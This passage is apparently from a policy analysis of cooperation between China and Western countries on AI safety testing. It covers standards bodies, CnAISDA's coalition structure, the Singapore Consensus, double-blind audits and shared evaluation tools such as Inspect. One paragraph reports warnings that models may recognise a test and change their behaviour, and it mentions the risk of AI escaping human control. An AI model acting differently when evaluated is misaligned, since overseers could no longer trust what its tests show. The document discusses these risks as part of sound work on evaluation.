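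By July 2025, 22 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments promoted by CAICT, which include safety testing. A new clause commits them to use international exchanges to share their experience of identifying, assessing and reducing risks. Concordia AI found the companies' published accounts of their practices fairly generic, so a foreign tester would learn little from them about a particular model.

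The Action Plan also urges faster work on standards through international bodies, including the ISO and the IEC. China and the United States take part in the joint ISO/IEC committee on AI, so they already have a place to negotiate technical definitions. But the committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI, so two companies can comply with it while using entirely different tests.

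Industry may offer a quicker route to shared hazard categories. MLCommons, whose hazard list Llama Guard follows, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful chatbot responses. It has worked with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation on a trial version in Chinese, which lets testers apply the same categories in both languages. Categories such as violent crime or child exploitation should transfer fairly well. But the Chinese standard's category of "harming the national image" has no counterpart on the MLCommons list, so a Chinese company would still need a second test to meet that standard.

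### Why CnAISDA can't simply sign for China

AISI and CAISI test models themselves, so either could exchange results directly with a foreign counterpart. CnAISDA launched alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found few signs that it would evaluate advanced models itself. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, they describe it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad, though it also advises the government.

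CnAISDA's members, which include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, run tests using their own methods. They also differ in what they disclose. CAICT withholds most models' names, while Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes them. Singer and colleagues suggest that the network lets the Chinese government avoid favoring one of them. A foreign institute that signed an agreement with CnAISDA would therefore still have to decide whose results to accept.

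The network's authority is also hard to judge from outside. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, an official of China's main economic planning agency said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". That support is useful in talks, but it does not show that the network can bind regulators or companies. Singer and colleagues think the government probably supports the network mainly because it wants to take part in international discussions.

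CnAISDA's coalition structure need not prevent an agreement. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as coalitions, and Canada and France have taken part in the international network's joint tests. In trade agreements on mutual recognition, each government designates laboratories whose results the other will accept. China could designate one CnAISDA member in the same way, but it would have to choose one member over the others, which it has so far avoided.

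### What Chinese and Western experts have agreed on

Experts have found it easier to agree than governments have. In July 2025, scientists from China, the United States, Canada and elsewhere signed a statement in Shanghai calling for global red lines on AI behaviour that outsiders could verify. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which came out of a meeting in Singapore in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, goes into more detail on testing.

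The contributors included staff of AISI, the EU's AI Office, CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic. The published list includes nobody from CAISI or NIST. All contributors took part as individuals, so the document does not commit their employers, and it covers research priorities rather than policy. But people who run official tests in Britain and China put their names to the same account of what a good test needs.

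*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), written with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, treats risk evaluations, risk management standards and carefully defined thresholds as areas where competitors may gain by cooperating. Official practice differs most on thresholds. A threshold for help with biological weapons would be a more promising start than one for political speech, because neither government wants terrorists to get such help.

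Loss of control is another candidate. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. Framework 3.0 and the Singapore Consensus also both warn that models may recognise a test and change their behaviour. If Chinese and American testers found the same behaviour in their own models, they would have reason to tell each other, because it would undermine both sides' tests.

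Casper and Mindermann also discuss a "double-blind" arrangement for outside testing, in which the tester could not see the model's parameters and the developer could not see the exact tests. They say researchers know how to build secure systems for outside audits, but still need to work out how much access each test needs and how to make the systems efficient.

Such a system would currently help Chinese testers more than American ones. CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model and run secret questions on its own servers. A Chinese laboratory testing a closed American model has to send its questions to the model's developer, which could record them. China may therefore want secure access as part of any deal on mutual recognition, and American companies would need assurance that it protected their models.

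### Whether shared tools become standards by habit

Tools can spread without any of these agreements, and one argument is that common standards will emerge this way. A laboratory that adopts Inspect doesn't have to build its own framework. Its staff learn the software and take that knowledge to their next employer. Once the laboratory has hundreds of logs in one format, switching frameworks would make new results harder to compare with old ones. Each new user also makes the tool more useful to the others, because they have more people to exchange tasks and logs with.

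Frequent testing strengthens these incentives, because a company that repeats a test twelve times a year saves more by reusing software than one that tests once before release. The Chinese standard asks companies to update their question banks every month and to have procedures for new safety assessments after important model updates. Habit also influences which tests companies use while official procedures remain slow. ITU describes industry testing as voluntary and poorly coordinated, and says formal standards need to be made much faster.

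The best official evidence for the argument comes from the international network. Its guide named Inspect and Moonshot as examples only after members had used both in joint exercises, but those members had already agreed to work together.

Rivals have been less likely to keep using each other's frameworks out of habit. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, stopped citing Inspect within seven months. A laboratory that runs a few experiments in a framework can leave it fairly easily, but leaving would be much harder for one that has trained dozens of staff to use it and built a cloud platform on it, as METR has.

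Chinese policy also gives companies reasons to be wary of foreign tools. TC260 warns that some countries use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software, tools and services. Inspect's licence would let a Chinese laboratory keep using and changing the copy it already had, so a cut-off would do limited harm at first. Over time, however, the laboratory could miss corrections and new features, and its version would diverge from the British one. Companies following the national standard are also expected to audit the open-source code they use in development, which adds work to adopting a free tool.

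CAISI is tasked with ensuring US dominance of international standards, which gives Chinese officials a further reason to distrust American benchmarks. American officials could be just as suspicious of a Chinese tool that Beijing promoted through its new cooperation organisation. British software may be easier for both sides to accept, though Britain's close work with CAISI makes it look less neutral to Chinese officials.

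Habitual use of the same tools is even less likely to lead countries to adopt the same thresholds. If a Chinese company gave Llama Guard the 31 Chinese risks and used it to check for the 90% pass mark, the company would be applying a Chinese rule with an American tool, and the two countries' definitions of harm would be no closer.

Casper and Mindermann offer a more hopeful comparison from aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. The comparison partly fits AI, because a serious AI accident could damage trust in every developer, just as a crash can frighten passengers away from every airline. But Boeing and Airbus work under regulators who can inspect their factories, and most of what the two companies share does not reveal how to make a weapon. Aviation regulators also keep the right to decide for themselves when to ground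 an aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded it two days before the United States did.

Common practice may have the best chance of developing in test records, because two governments can agree on what a report should contain without agreeing on what result is acceptable. The Singapore Consensus asks testers to document the system's version, its environment, the task, the methods used to draw out its abilities, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect its behaviour to a real risk. An Inspect log already contains much of this. The main exception is the assumptions, which testers in London, Washington and Shanghai would each have to write down themselves.
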